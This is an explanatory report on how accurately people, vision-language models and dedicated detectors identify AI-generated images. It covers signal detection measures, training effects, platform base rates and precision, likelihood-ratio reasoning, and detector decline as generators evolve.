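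People scored much higher on a similar online test. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), participants practised on four portraits with feedback, then saw ten real portraits and ten that ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3 had made in July 2025. A later analysis of the same data, *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), reports an average score of 85% for 1,667 adults.

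That average depends heavily on age. Accuracy was 88.5% for people in their 20s, 87.7% in their 30s, 80.5% in their 40s, 71.8% in their 50s and 65.9% in their 60s. The participants were volunteers who found the test through online communities and social media, and 78% were in their 20s or 30s. Weighting each age group equally would give an average of about 79%. Participants on computers scored 3.65 percentage points higher than those on phones. Accuracy also fell faster with age on phones, although few older participants used computers.

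The choice of generator can matter as much as age. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 524 people could tell real faces from generated ones, assigning each person to one of five generators. Before any training, people who judged single images were right 57% of the time for StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020, but 78% for images made through GPT-5 and 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024. The newer generators often made faces look too polished, which people noticed without help, whereas many of the GANs' mistakes were in fine texture or small details such as earrings.

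Some recent generators still produce images that people often fail to spot. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 people on the kinds of photograph that customers send with complaints and insurance claims, such as dented cars and spoiled food. They gave the same descriptions to six recent generators and did not select the best results. Participants caught 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 49% of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image, so testing people on a single generator can give a misleading picture of how well they detect generated images.

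Accuracy may also depend on what the image shows. In Li and colleagues' study of RRDataset, 192 participants judged images in a quiet room on a 4K display. Those who saw everyday scenes averaged 69% accuracy, and those who saw wars, disasters, political events and similar subjects averaged 60%. Both groups correctly identified about 80% of the authentic images, but the everyday-scenes group caught 58% of the synthetic images and the other group caught 40%. Differences between the generators could also explain the gap, because the synthetic everyday images in RRDataset included output from older generators, while those of wars and disasters came from two newer ones.

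Resharing made the task harder. In the first of two rounds of testing, participants identified 46% of the unaltered synthetic images of wars, disasters and similar subjects, but only 23% of those that had passed through social media and messaging apps. The 69% and 60% figures average both rounds. Participants studied a few examples between rounds, and accuracy rose from 65% to 73% on everyday scenes and from 55% to 65% on the other subjects. Everyone saw the examples, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

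Pavão's participants spent an average of 7 seconds on each picture and did better when they looked longer. Tan and colleagues found the opposite, with accuracy falling from 72% for the fastest fifth of answers (a median of 12 seconds) to 61% for the slowest fifth (about two minutes). Both findings are plausible, since a glance may be too short to notice a flaw, and people spend two minutes on a picture mainly when they can't find anything decisive in it.

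### Separating skill from suspicion

A person's accuracy, like a classifier's, does not show which kind of mistake they tend to make. Psychologists therefore use two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, describes how well a person separates synthetic from authentic images. The criterion, c, describes which answer the person leans towards. If H is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

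d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The function Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that viewers form an impression of how artificial each image looks, and that these impressions follow one bell curve for authentic images and another for synthetic ones. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′. The criterion, c, is the point beyond which the viewer answers "AI", measured from the midpoint between the centres. A viewer with a negative c leans towards answering "AI", and one with a positive c leans towards "real". The criterion works like a classifier's threshold, except that viewers set it themselves, usually without realising it.

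The adults in Kim and colleagues' data identified 84.7% of the AI portraits and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the real ones. Since Z(0.847) is about 1.02 and Z(0.143) is about −1.07, d′ is about 2.1 and c is close to 0. The table gives the same calculation for other studies, using their average rates.

| Study | True positive rate | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | 52% | 44% | 0.2 | 0.0 |
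| Li and colleagues, wars, disasters and similar | 40% | 21% | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| Tan and colleagues | 65% | 36% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues, everyday scenes | 58% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | 85% | 14% | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Participants in Li and colleagues' study tended to answer "real", especially for news subjects. Yet 89% of those who saw news subjects said they chose "AI-generated" when they could not decide. This does not strictly contradict their actual answers, because it covers only undecided cases, but people who describe themselves as suspicious may still accept most of what they see.

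Tan and colleagues' participants were somewhat more suspicious of images from Gemini 3 Pro Image than of authentic photographs. They called 49% of the generated images synthetic but only 36% of the authentic ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. Tan and colleagues describe the 49% detection rate as indistinguishable from chance, but it would be chance performance only if participants had called authentic photographs synthetic about as often.

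Sensitivity can fall below zero, which happens when people judge authentic images to be synthetic more often than they do synthetic images. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary participants caught about 30% of synthetic faces and had a d′ of nearly −0.5, so the synthetic faces looked more real to them than the real ones. Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional memory for faces, didn't have this bias, but they caught only 41% of synthetic faces and, with a d′ of 0.02, did about as well as guessing.

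### People and vision-language models

Kim and colleagues gave 19 vision-language models almost the same test that the human participants took. Each model saw four labelled examples and then judged 198 portraits, one at a time. Real and AI portraits counted equally in the score. The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 scored about 87%, roughly level with people in their 20s and 30s. Four weeks later, the researchers tested five new releases, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%.

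Claude Fable 5 detected all 132 AI portraits but called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated, which reduced its score to 88.6%. The table compares these two models with the two most biased ones from June. Some values are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
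| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 |

Fable 5 had the highest sensitivity (d′) of any model or age group. People in their 20s had a d′ of about 2.4, and people in every age group stayed close to a neutral criterion. A viewer with a neutral criterion gets the same proportion of real and synthetic images right, and the z-score of that proportion is d′/2. If the models were also neutral, Fable 5 would get about 96% of each right and Sol about 94%. A platform might get closer to those figures by using the models' confidence ratings to set its own threshold, but if it used the verdicts as given, Fable 5 would wrongly flag nearly a quarter of genuine portraits.

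The models were also inconsistent. Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different labelled examples, and on average a model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the images. Fable 5 was the most consistent, changing its answer on 11% of them. Its score averaged 91.9% over the five repeats and Sol's averaged 92.1%, although Sol's fell to 84.5% in one repeat. Both sets of portraits were publicly available before the test, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores.

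Models' explanations were a poor guide to whether their answers were right. The explanations often described AI portraits as too smooth, but they described misjudged real photographs the same way. When a model's explanation called a real photograph too smooth, its accuracy was 78 points lower than usual for real photographs. A moderator who read only the explanation could easily find it convincing.

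How well models detect synthetic images depends on the generator, as it does for people. Tan and colleagues tested four slightly older models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on their evidence photographs. None of the four labeled any of the 200 authentic photographs synthetic, but on average they detected only 6% of the images from Gemini 3 Pro Image. People detected 49% of those images but wrongly labeled 36% of authentic photographs synthetic, including half of the receipts.

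The models tended to make the same mistakes, but these had little in common with people's mistakes. A human reviewer could therefore catch some fakes that a second model would miss. However, if a platform flagged every picture that either the person or the model called synthetic, it would also flag every real picture that the person mistook for a fake.

People seem to do better on video in some tests. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones, and were equally confident about both. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.93 for people on five-second clips, compared with 0.69 for one of the stronger automated detectors. But the pooled accuracy for video in *As good as chance* was only 57%, so the first two studies may have used unusually easy clips or had more skilled viewers than usual.

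### Whether training helps

Training can teach people to spot more fakes, but it can also make them distrust genuine pictures. Guo and colleagues compared a general course on the flaws of five image generators with short courses that each covered one. After the general course, people became significantly worse at recognising real faces in three of the five groups. Overall accuracy in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 group fell from 88% to 81%. The course on that generator alone raised accuracy from 89% to 97%. None of the single-generator courses significantly reduced accuracy on real faces.

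The researchers retested 342 participants five months later and found no significant decline from their scores just after training. That is encouraging for teaching these skills, but someone scrolling through a feed doesn't know which generator to look for, so the results of the general course are a better guide to what a public education campaign might achieve.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute training session for 32 US government intelligence analysts, designed to avoid making them too suspicious. Each analyst judged 40 images before the session and 40 more after it. The trainer showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. The real ones had ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, to teach the analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image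 is synthetic.

Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy from 72% to 82%, a gain they estimate at 9 percentage points. They attribute most of it to a 14.2-point gain on real images. The 4-point gain on AI-generated images was not statistically significant. If correct, this would be unusual, because earlier training on faces generally made people better at catching fakes and worse at recognising real photographs.

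However, the published figures probably overstate the benefit for real images. One group of analysts judged image set A before training and set B afterwards, while the other group did the reverse. The reported gains are the second group's improvement minus the first group's, even though both groups received the training. The table shows the accuracies implied by the published regression.

| Images | First group, before (set A) | First group, after (set B) | Second group, before (set B) | Second group, after (set A) | Average change |
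|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 73% | 68% | 78% | +5.5 points |
| Authentic | 67% | 63% | 61% | 71% | +3 points |
| Synthetic | 78% | 84% | 77% | 87% | +8 points |

On authentic images, the second group improved by 10 points and the first got worse by 4. The reported gain of 14 points is the difference between those changes, but the average gain was 3 points. Set A was probably easier, which would explain why the second group improved more, since it finished with that set.

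The researchers' separate analysis of sensitivity avoids this problem by averaging the two groups. In that analysis, d′ rose significantly, by 0.36, and responses shifted slightly towards "AI", though that shift was not significant. The training probably improved the analysts' judgment, mainly by helping them catch synthetic images, and there is no clear sign that it made them worse at recognising authentic ones. With only 32 participants, a modest effect in either direction would be hard to detect.

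### Judging images in groups

Combining several people's answers can cancel out individual mistakes, but only if the mistakes differ. If 11 people judge a picture independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 75% chance of being right. Only 26% of people were right about the most deceptive picture in Pavão's test, and a majority of 11 such people would have about a 4% chance. Voting therefore improves accuracy on pictures that most people judge correctly and reduces it on pictures that fool most people.

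The Reddit community r/RealOrAI offers a test outside the laboratory. Members post pictures, videos and recordings and discuss whether they are AI-generated. In some posts, the submitter already knows the answer and sends it privately to a bot. After 12 hours, the bot publishes the community's overall view, along with the answer if the submitter has sent it.

*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) compared a community's judgments with the submitters' answers for 285 posts. The community was right about 72.3% of them. It wrongly judged 55 of the 166 real items to be AI-generated and missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated ones. Its true positive rate was therefore 80% and its false positive rate 33%, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of −0.2. Members read each other's comments, so their judgments were not independent. The posts were not typical of a social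 media feed, since people had chosen them as a challenge, and the results depend on the submitters having answered honestly.

Over the year, the odds that the community would call a real item AI-generated rose by about 16% a month. The community also seemed to get better at catching AI-generated items, though that trend narrowly missed statistical significance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. A greater willingness to call items AI-generated explains this pattern better than a loss of skill does.

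Most comments that gave reasons relied on what people could see or hear, such as lighting, anatomy or visual glitches. Only 4% traced the item to a source. Evidence about the source appeared about four times as often in the bot's summaries of the discussions, which suggests that a group can benefit when one member finds the original, even if everyone else is guessing from appearance.

That kind of search takes time. On X, users can write Community Notes to add context to misleading posts. In CONVEX, a dataset of these notes, the first note on an AI image appeared after a median delay of about 12 hours.

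### Moderators and fact-checkers

Paid moderators and professional fact-checkers might do better than the participants in these experiments, but no published test appears to measure how accurately either group identifies AI-generated images. Kamali and colleagues note that few studies have evaluated training for journalists, content moderators and other professionals whose decisions have practical consequences.

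Their own analysts, the closest comparison, had no obvious advantage over the public before training. They scored 72%, while members of the public scored about 75% on the larger collection from which the researchers took the images. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics scored 63%, compared with about 74% for those with some, but those with more than a year of experience did no better than those with less than a year. Each of these groups had only about ten people.

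Tests like these also leave out much of what a fact-checker does. Li and colleagues gave their participants no internet access, and Tan and colleagues did not let theirs zoom in. A fact-checker can call a witness, compare a street with satellite images or ask a photographer for the original file.

Sometimes the only reliable check is to visit the scene. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services. An inspection can show whether the damage is real however realistic the picture is, but a platform cannot inspect every scene its users post.

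Outside evidence can mislead as well. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which searching online to check misinformation made people more likely to believe it. GIJN advises investigative journalists to combine several methods and estimate a probability instead of seeking a definite verdict. Such an estimate is useful to an editor who can delay publication or explain the doubt to readers, but a moderator usually has to choose whether to act on a post.

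Moderators also see a different mix of real and generated images from the even split in most experiments. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking for fake IDs, found that participants made more mistakes on whichever kind of case was rarer. They missed more mismatches when only 20% of the faces did not match the ID, and wrongly rejected more genuine ones when only 20% did match. If the same happens with AI images, a moderator who reviews ordinary posts will miss more fakes than the laboratory results suggest, while one who reviews mostly synthetic images will wrongly reject more real photographs.

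## What does a positive result mean when most posts are real?

Precision is the probability that a flagged post is synthetic. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all posts that are synthetic. Many of the tests in earlier sections used equal numbers of authentic and synthetic images. On a platform with 99 authentic posts for every synthetic one, a classifier with the same error rates can be wrong about most of the posts it flags.

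### Bayes' rule for a flagged post

Suppose that a stream has N posts and that a fraction π of them are synthetic. With a true positive rate TPR and a false positive rate FPR, the classifier flags π × TPR × N synthetic posts and (1 − π) × FPR × N authentic ones. Precision is the number of synthetic posts flagged divided by the total number flagged, so N cancels:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

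This is Bayes' rule. To apply it to Meta's production classifier, we need a false positive rate, but Yang and colleagues at Meta reported only a precision of 0.886 and a recall (true positive rate) of 0.853. Synthetic images made up 15% of their final training set. If the test set had the same mix, the rule can be rearranged to give the missing rate:

FPR = π × TPR × (1 − precision) / [(1 − π) × precision]

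= 0.15 × 0.853 × 0.114 / (0.85 × 0.886) ≈ 0.019

A false positive rate of 1.9% sounds low. The table applies it to an illustrative five million posts a day.

| Base rate | Synthetic posts flagged | Authentic posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,066,000 | 73,000 | 94% |
| 15% | 640,000 | 82,000 | 89% |
| 5% | 213,000 | 92,000 | 70% |
| 1% | 43,000 | 96,000 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 97,000 | 4% |

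The number of authentic posts flagged barely changes because most posts are authentic in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer synthetic posts to find. It is a base-rate fallacy to assume that a 2% false positive rate makes a flag 98% reliable.

The 1.9% false positive rate is uncertain. The accuracy, precision and recall reported for a related experiment in the same paper imply that about 16% of its test posts were synthetic. If the same share applied here, the false positive rate would be 2.1% and precision at a 1% base rate would be 29%. Errors in Meta's automatic labels could matter more, because some apparent false alarms may have been synthetic posts that nobody had described as AI. If half of them were, the false positive rate would be about 1% and precision at a 1% base rate about 47%. But the pipeline's filtering may also have removed confusing photographs and made the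 test too easy.

When synthetic posts are rare, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching extra fakes does. If Meta's classifier caught every synthetic post, its precision at a 1% base rate would rise only from 31% to 34%. Cutting its false positive rate by 90% would raise precision to 82%. To reach 90% precision, the classifier could flag no more than about one authentic post in 1,000.

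A small test cannot confirm a rate that low. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on 1,000 authentic photographs, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, because a classifier with that rate would label all 1,000 correctly about 5% of the time. In the portrait test in the previous section, GPT-5.6 Sol's false positive rate of 1.5% came from a single mistake on 66 real photographs.

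*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar example with 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless cases. When the share of attacks falls from 1% to 0.1%, precision falls from 47.6% to 8.3%, but the AUC stays the same. The paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, because the true rate is rarely known. It also suggests checking only the most consequential interactions, where attacks may be more common. A platform could similarly run its classifier only on posts that users have reported, although authentic posts that get reported may be harder to classify than other authentic posts.

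Detectors with the same accuracy can differ widely in precision, the share of flagged items that are actually synthetic. *Fusion Under Component Failure* tested a single detector and a combination of several on 2,000 faces, half of them synthetic, and both were 94.7% accurate. The single detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of the authentic faces, and the combination wrongly flagged 6.6%. If only 1% of the faces were synthetic, precision would be 57% for the single detector and 13% for the combination.

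A test set of mostly synthetic images can make a useless classifier look good. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), 79% of the images are fake. One vision-language model scored 71% for accuracy and 0.83 for F1, which combines precision and recall, even though it flagged all 21 authentic images as fake. It flagged only about 90% of the fakes, so a flag from this model was very slight evidence that an image was real.

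### How many posts are synthetic?

Researchers have estimated base rates by collecting posts and judging each one. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, by Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) for AI Forensics, covers the top 30 search results for each of 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Two people judged each post without seeing its labels or hashtags. The researchers found AI-generated images or video in about 25% of the TikTok results.

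For Instagram, the report gives 4.9%, but its country totals add up to 19 of 690 results, or 2.8%. With the error rates of Meta's classifier, precision would be 69% at the higher figure and 55% at the lower one. Both platforms' figures count a post once for every search in which it appeared. They may not apply to other topics, because the researchers chose some hashtags after AI images on those subjects had gone viral.

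More recent samples also come from subjects where synthetic media is a known problem. Rijsbosch and colleagues found deepfakes in 11% of the posts they collected in August 2026 with search terms such as "war" and "politician", and in 32% of those collected with AI-related terms. The 11% probably misses the most convincing fakes, and it excludes synthetic posts that nobody would mistake for real, such as cartoons.

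Viewers can see a different mix of posts from the one users upload, because some posts get far more views than others. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) therefore sampled posts in proportion to their views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be selected as one with 10,000. Fact-checkers judged 500 posts per platform in each of four countries, all from October 2025 and on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. They checked only the misleading posts for AI-generated images and video, so multiplying the published share of posts that were misleading by the published share of those that contained AI-generated media gives a minimum for synthetic media in the whole sample.

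| Platform | Misleading posts | Share of those with AI visuals | Misleading posts with AI visuals, as a share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| X | 11% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

The last column excludes accurate or harmless synthetic posts, so it is more relevant to a platform that wants to act only on deceptive ones. On Instagram, deceptive synthetic posts made up about one in 500 sampled posts.

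Base rates also vary within a platform. *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, by the video-editing company Kapwing, counted low-quality AI videos among 10,742 TikToks in May 2026. They made up 57.4% of children's videos but 1.3% of fashion videos. If Meta's error rates applied to both categories, 98% of flags on children's videos would be correct, compared with 37% on fashion videos. A single platform-wide threshold would therefore be much less reliable for fashion creators.

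Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 59% of the first 500 videos as AI slop, compared with 21% in a similar test on YouTube Shorts. Each figure comes from one account. Its definition of slop includes compilations with AI-written scripts and voiceovers, even if a camera recorded the footage, but excludes polished synthetic videos.

Estimates can also go out of date quickly. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites crowdsourced data in which AI-generated visuals were under 0.5% of image posts through late 2023. None of these studies measured the base rate for all posts on a platform. The 1% in the worked example is lower than most of the shares researchers found, but their searches concentrated on subjects that attract synthetic media.

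### Measuring the base rate with an imperfect detector

Judging posts by hand is slow, so researchers who want larger samples use a detector. The result then depends on the detector's errors, which are also hard to measure without knowing which posts are synthetic. In the example with a 1% base rate, Meta's classifier would flag about 139,000 of five million posts, or 2.8%. A platform that reported this as the share of synthetic posts would overstate that share almost threefold. If no posts were synthetic, the classifier would still flag 1.9% of them.

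The standard correction starts from the share of posts that the detector flags, a, which includes both correct flags and false alarms:

a = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For Meta's classifier, the estimated base rate is (0.0277 − 0.0194) / (0.853 − 0.0194), or 1%. But this correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate when synthetic posts are rare. If the platform put the false positive rate at 2.5% instead of 1.9%, it would estimate a base rate of only 0.3%.

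*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind and covers posts about the 2024 US presidential election. It used GPT-4o to judge whether each of about 2.5 million images from July to September 2024 was AI-generated. GPT-4o gave a usable answer for about 90% of the images and classified 12.33% of those as AI-generated. The study did not correct this figure for GPT-4o's errors.

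GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.96 in a test on 1,200 AI-generated images and 1,200 others. Different combinations of errors can produce that score, and each leads to a different base rate. The last row of the table instead uses GPT-4o's error rates on reshared images in Li and colleagues' RRDataset.

| Assumed errors | True positive rate | False positive rate | Corrected share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
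| F1 of 0.96, no false alarms | 92% | 0% | 13% |
| F1 of 0.96, equal error rates | 96% | 4% | 9% |
| F1 of 0.96, no missed fakes | 100% | 8.3% | 4% |
| RRDataset, reshared images | 79% | 10% | 3% |

The published 12% is therefore compatible with a true share of about 3% to 13%. The lower values are worth taking seriously because the non-AI images in the researchers' test came from LAION, a general collection of web images, rather than from X. Campaign graphics and often-reshared pictures may cause more false alarms than LAION images.

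Errors like these can also distort conclusions about who posts synthetic media. Chen and colleagues examined the 128 accounts whose AI images spread most widely and classified 64 as right-leaning and 24 as left-leaning. If one side posts more of the polished graphics that GPT-4o mistakes for AI, the detector would account for part of that difference. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes the same problem in another field. When a rule selects the items in a dataset, its false positives resemble its true positives, so the errors are hard to notice from the data.

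Checking a random sample by hand does not fully solve the problem. In the example with a 1% base rate, 1,000 posts that Meta's classifier had not flagged would contain only one or two synthetic ones. Reviewers with the average adult's false positive rate in the portrait test, about 14%, would call around 140 of the authentic posts synthetic. The platform would need better evidence, such as original camera files or records from the generators, for at least part of the sample.

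### Combining evidence with likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is easier to use with several pieces of evidence when it is written in odds. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 that a post is synthetic. A likelihood ratio is how much more often a test result occurs for synthetic items than for authentic ones, and each result multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

When Meta's classifier flags a post, the likelihood ratio is TPR / FPR, or 0.853 / 0.0194, which is about 44. This raises the odds that the post is synthetic from 1:99 to 44:99, or a 31% chance, as in the first table. If the classifier does not flag the post, the ratio is (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR), or about 0.15, and the chance falls from 1% to 0.15%.

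Suppose the platform then sends the flagged post to a human reviewer. The average adult in the portrait test caught 84.7% of AI portraits and wrongly flagged 14.3% of real ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.9. If a reviewer with that accuracy independently agrees with the classifier, the odds rise to about 2.6 to 1, or a 72% chance that the post is synthetic. If the reviewer disagrees, the chance falls to about 7%.

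So even when both agree, more than a quarter of such posts would be authentic. The result also depends heavily on the reviewer. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people who judged photographs of dented cars and spoiled food caught 65% of the synthetic ones and wrongly flagged 36% of the authentic ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If one of them agreed, the chance that a post is synthetic would rise only from 31% to 45%.

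### Why errors are rarely independent

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a photograph that the classifier has already misjudged. In practice, the same feature may mislead both. A portrait with soft lighting and heavy make-up can look too smooth to a classifier and to a person. The correct ratio for the reviewer's answer is

P(reviewer says synthetic | synthetic and flagged) / P(reviewer says synthetic | authentic and flagged)

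If the reviewer mistakes 40% of the authentic photographs flagged by the classifier for synthetic ones, instead of 14.3%, and still recognises 84.7% of the synthetic ones, the ratio falls from 5.9 to 2.1. The reviewer's agreement then raises the chance that a flagged photograph is synthetic from 31% to 49%, instead of to 72%. A reviewer who can see the classifier's verdict may also be inclined to agree with it, so the platform would get more useful evidence by hiding the verdict until the reviewer has answered.

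Several flags on posts from one account can be misleading because the classifier may repeat the same error. If an account's posts are either all synthetic or all authentic, and the classifier's errors are independent, two flagged posts would raise the chance that the account's posts are synthetic from 1% to 95%. But if the classifier misjudges a photographer's polished style every time, the second flag adds almost no evidence.

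Adding detectors helps only if they make different mistakes, so a person may add more information than a second vision-language model, even if the person is less accurate.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* describes a system that combined five scores from three detectors. Three of the scores came from versions of one detector that shared a preprocessing step. When the researchers gave the system a single-pixel image, all three versions failed together, and so did one of the other detectors. The remaining detector gave a 2% probability that the image was AI-generated, but the system reported 99.85%.

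The error came from how the system handled missing scores. If a detector fails for a technical reason unrelated to whether an image is synthetic, the failure should have a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The program that combined the scores was trained without any missing scores, and when all five were missing for a one-pixel image, it gave a 99.95% chance that the image was AI-generated. Requiring scores from at least two different detector designs would have prevented this error. One-pixel images are rare on social media, but corrupt files and unusual formats can also cause a detector to fail.

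### A watermark found and a watermark missing

Likelihood ratios also show how much less a missing watermark reveals than a detected one. Of the 17 generated files that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested, only four had a SynthID mark, or about 24%. Suppose that 24% of a platform's synthetic posts have one, that the decoder finds nearly all of those marks, and that it wrongly detects a mark in 0.1% of authentic posts, the rate that Google's researchers used in their tests. The likelihood ratios are then

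mark found: 0.235 / 0.001 ≈ 235

no mark found: 0.765 / 0.999 ≈ 0.77

If 1% of posts are synthetic, finding a mark raises the chance that a post is synthetic to 70%, while finding none lowers it only to 0.77%. If the classifier has already flagged the post, finding no mark lowers the chance only from 31% to 25%, assuming the two results are independent.

Even with such a reliable watermark, only 70% of detections would be correct because most posts are real. On five million posts a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 5,000 false detections alongside nearly 12,000 correct ones. A platform that screens every upload would need a stricter threshold than someone checking a single suspicious picture. If the platform could reduce the false positive rate to one in 100,000 without missing more watermarks, it would have about 50 false detections a day, and 99.6% of detections would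 be correct.

The 24% is a rough figure, because the researchers tested one or two files from each tool regardless of how many people use it. The share with a mark is probably lower among deceptive posts. If only 5% of those had a mark, the likelihood ratio for a missing mark would be about 0.95, so a negative result would barely lower the odds that a post was one of them.

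## How does detection hold up as generators and their users adapt?

The calculations in the previous section treat a detector's error rates as fixed, but those rates can rise after a platform starts using the detector. Developers keep improving generators, usually to please customers rather than to evade detection. Ordinary sharing strips metadata and fine detail from everyone's files. Some people hide or forge evidence on purpose. A platform can respond to new generators by retraining its detector, but retraining cannot bring back detail that compression has destroyed, and deliberate evaders can react to whatever the platform changes.

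### Community Notes on X

Notes that X users write on misleading posts record how synthetic media has spread. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built the CONVEX dataset from notes dated January 2021 to January 2026. Of 1.8 million notes, they kept those that mentioned a picture or video and whose posts were still online, which left 66,135 pairs of notes and posts about images and 86,131 about videos. They sorted the pairs with keywords and a vision-language model, and 87% to 95% of the labels agreed with a manual check, depending on the category.

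The table shows each category's share and its virality ratio. The ratio is a category's share of the most popular 1% of posts each month divided by its share of all posts with notes, so a value above 1 means the category is over-represented among viral posts.

| Category | Share of images | Share of videos | Virality ratio, images | Virality ratio, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
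| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% | 1.56 | 1.25 |

Miscaptioned media is by far the largest category, and even a perfect test for AI generation would catch none of it. The dataset contains only posts that someone challenged, so the 16.3% is not a base rate for X.

Notes about AI-generated media became more common over the period. Their number often jumped when more people gained access to a new generator, as with DALL-E 3 in August 2024, GPT-4o's image tool in April 2025 and, for video, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Easier tools probably led to more synthetic posts, but a well-publicised release may also make users quicker to suspect AI.

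A virality ratio of 1.56 would make AI-generated images about a quarter of the most popular images with notes. The ratio may overstate their appeal, because if users write notes on synthetic images mainly after they have spread widely, the dataset omits the obscure ones. AI-generated posts also attracted more likes, relative to replies and reposts, than miscaptioned ones did. Fewer replies mean fewer chances for someone to object, which could weaken a training pipeline like Meta's that uses comments to identify synthetic posts. However, among posts with notes, about 36% of those with AI-generated video had a note that reached consensus, compared with about 30% of those with other misleading video.

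Chrysidis and colleagues also tested three classifiers and three vision-language models, without retraining them, on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025. An equal number of miscaptioned images from the same years served as the authentic photographs. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate overall, at 69.9%. It correctly flagged 55% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 15% of the authentic ones. The table shows how four of the other detectors changed.

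| Detector | False positive rate, whole period | True positive rate, early 2023 | True positive rate, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 31% | 75% | 39% |
| B-Free | 28% | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 | 31% | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21% | 61% | 46% |

False positive rates stayed fairly stable, so most of the decline came from missed synthetic images. RINE's published accuracy implies a false positive rate of about 26% in early 2023 and 31% in late 2025. RINE was about 2.8 times as likely to flag a synthetic image as an authentic one in early 2023, but only about 1.3 times as likely in late 2025, so its later flags are little evidence that an image is synthetic.

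The labels in this test depend on what the note writers believed. Many writers cited AI tools, most often Grok, so Grok's score may partly measure agreement with its own earlier verdicts. The test also leaves out synthetic images so convincing that nobody wrote notes about them, so the real decline could be steeper.

### New generators and old training data

Detection rates may fall because detectors learned from older images, even if newer images still contain detectable traces. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 126,600 images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, and an equal number of real images of similar subjects. Of the 15 detectors tested as released, most were about 50% accurate, and three, including SAFE, caught no more than 0.2% of the synthetic images. Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection and tested them on the rest,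 as well as on two other recent collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37. The table gives the accuracy of six detectors, including the researchers' own, MAFDNet.

| Detector | As released | Retrained | Retrained, on DailyBench | Retrained, on Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAFDNet | – | 88.5% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| AIDE | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| LTD | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| CNNSpot | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
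| Ojha and colleagues' design | 52.9% | 78.5% | 52.9% | 62.0% |
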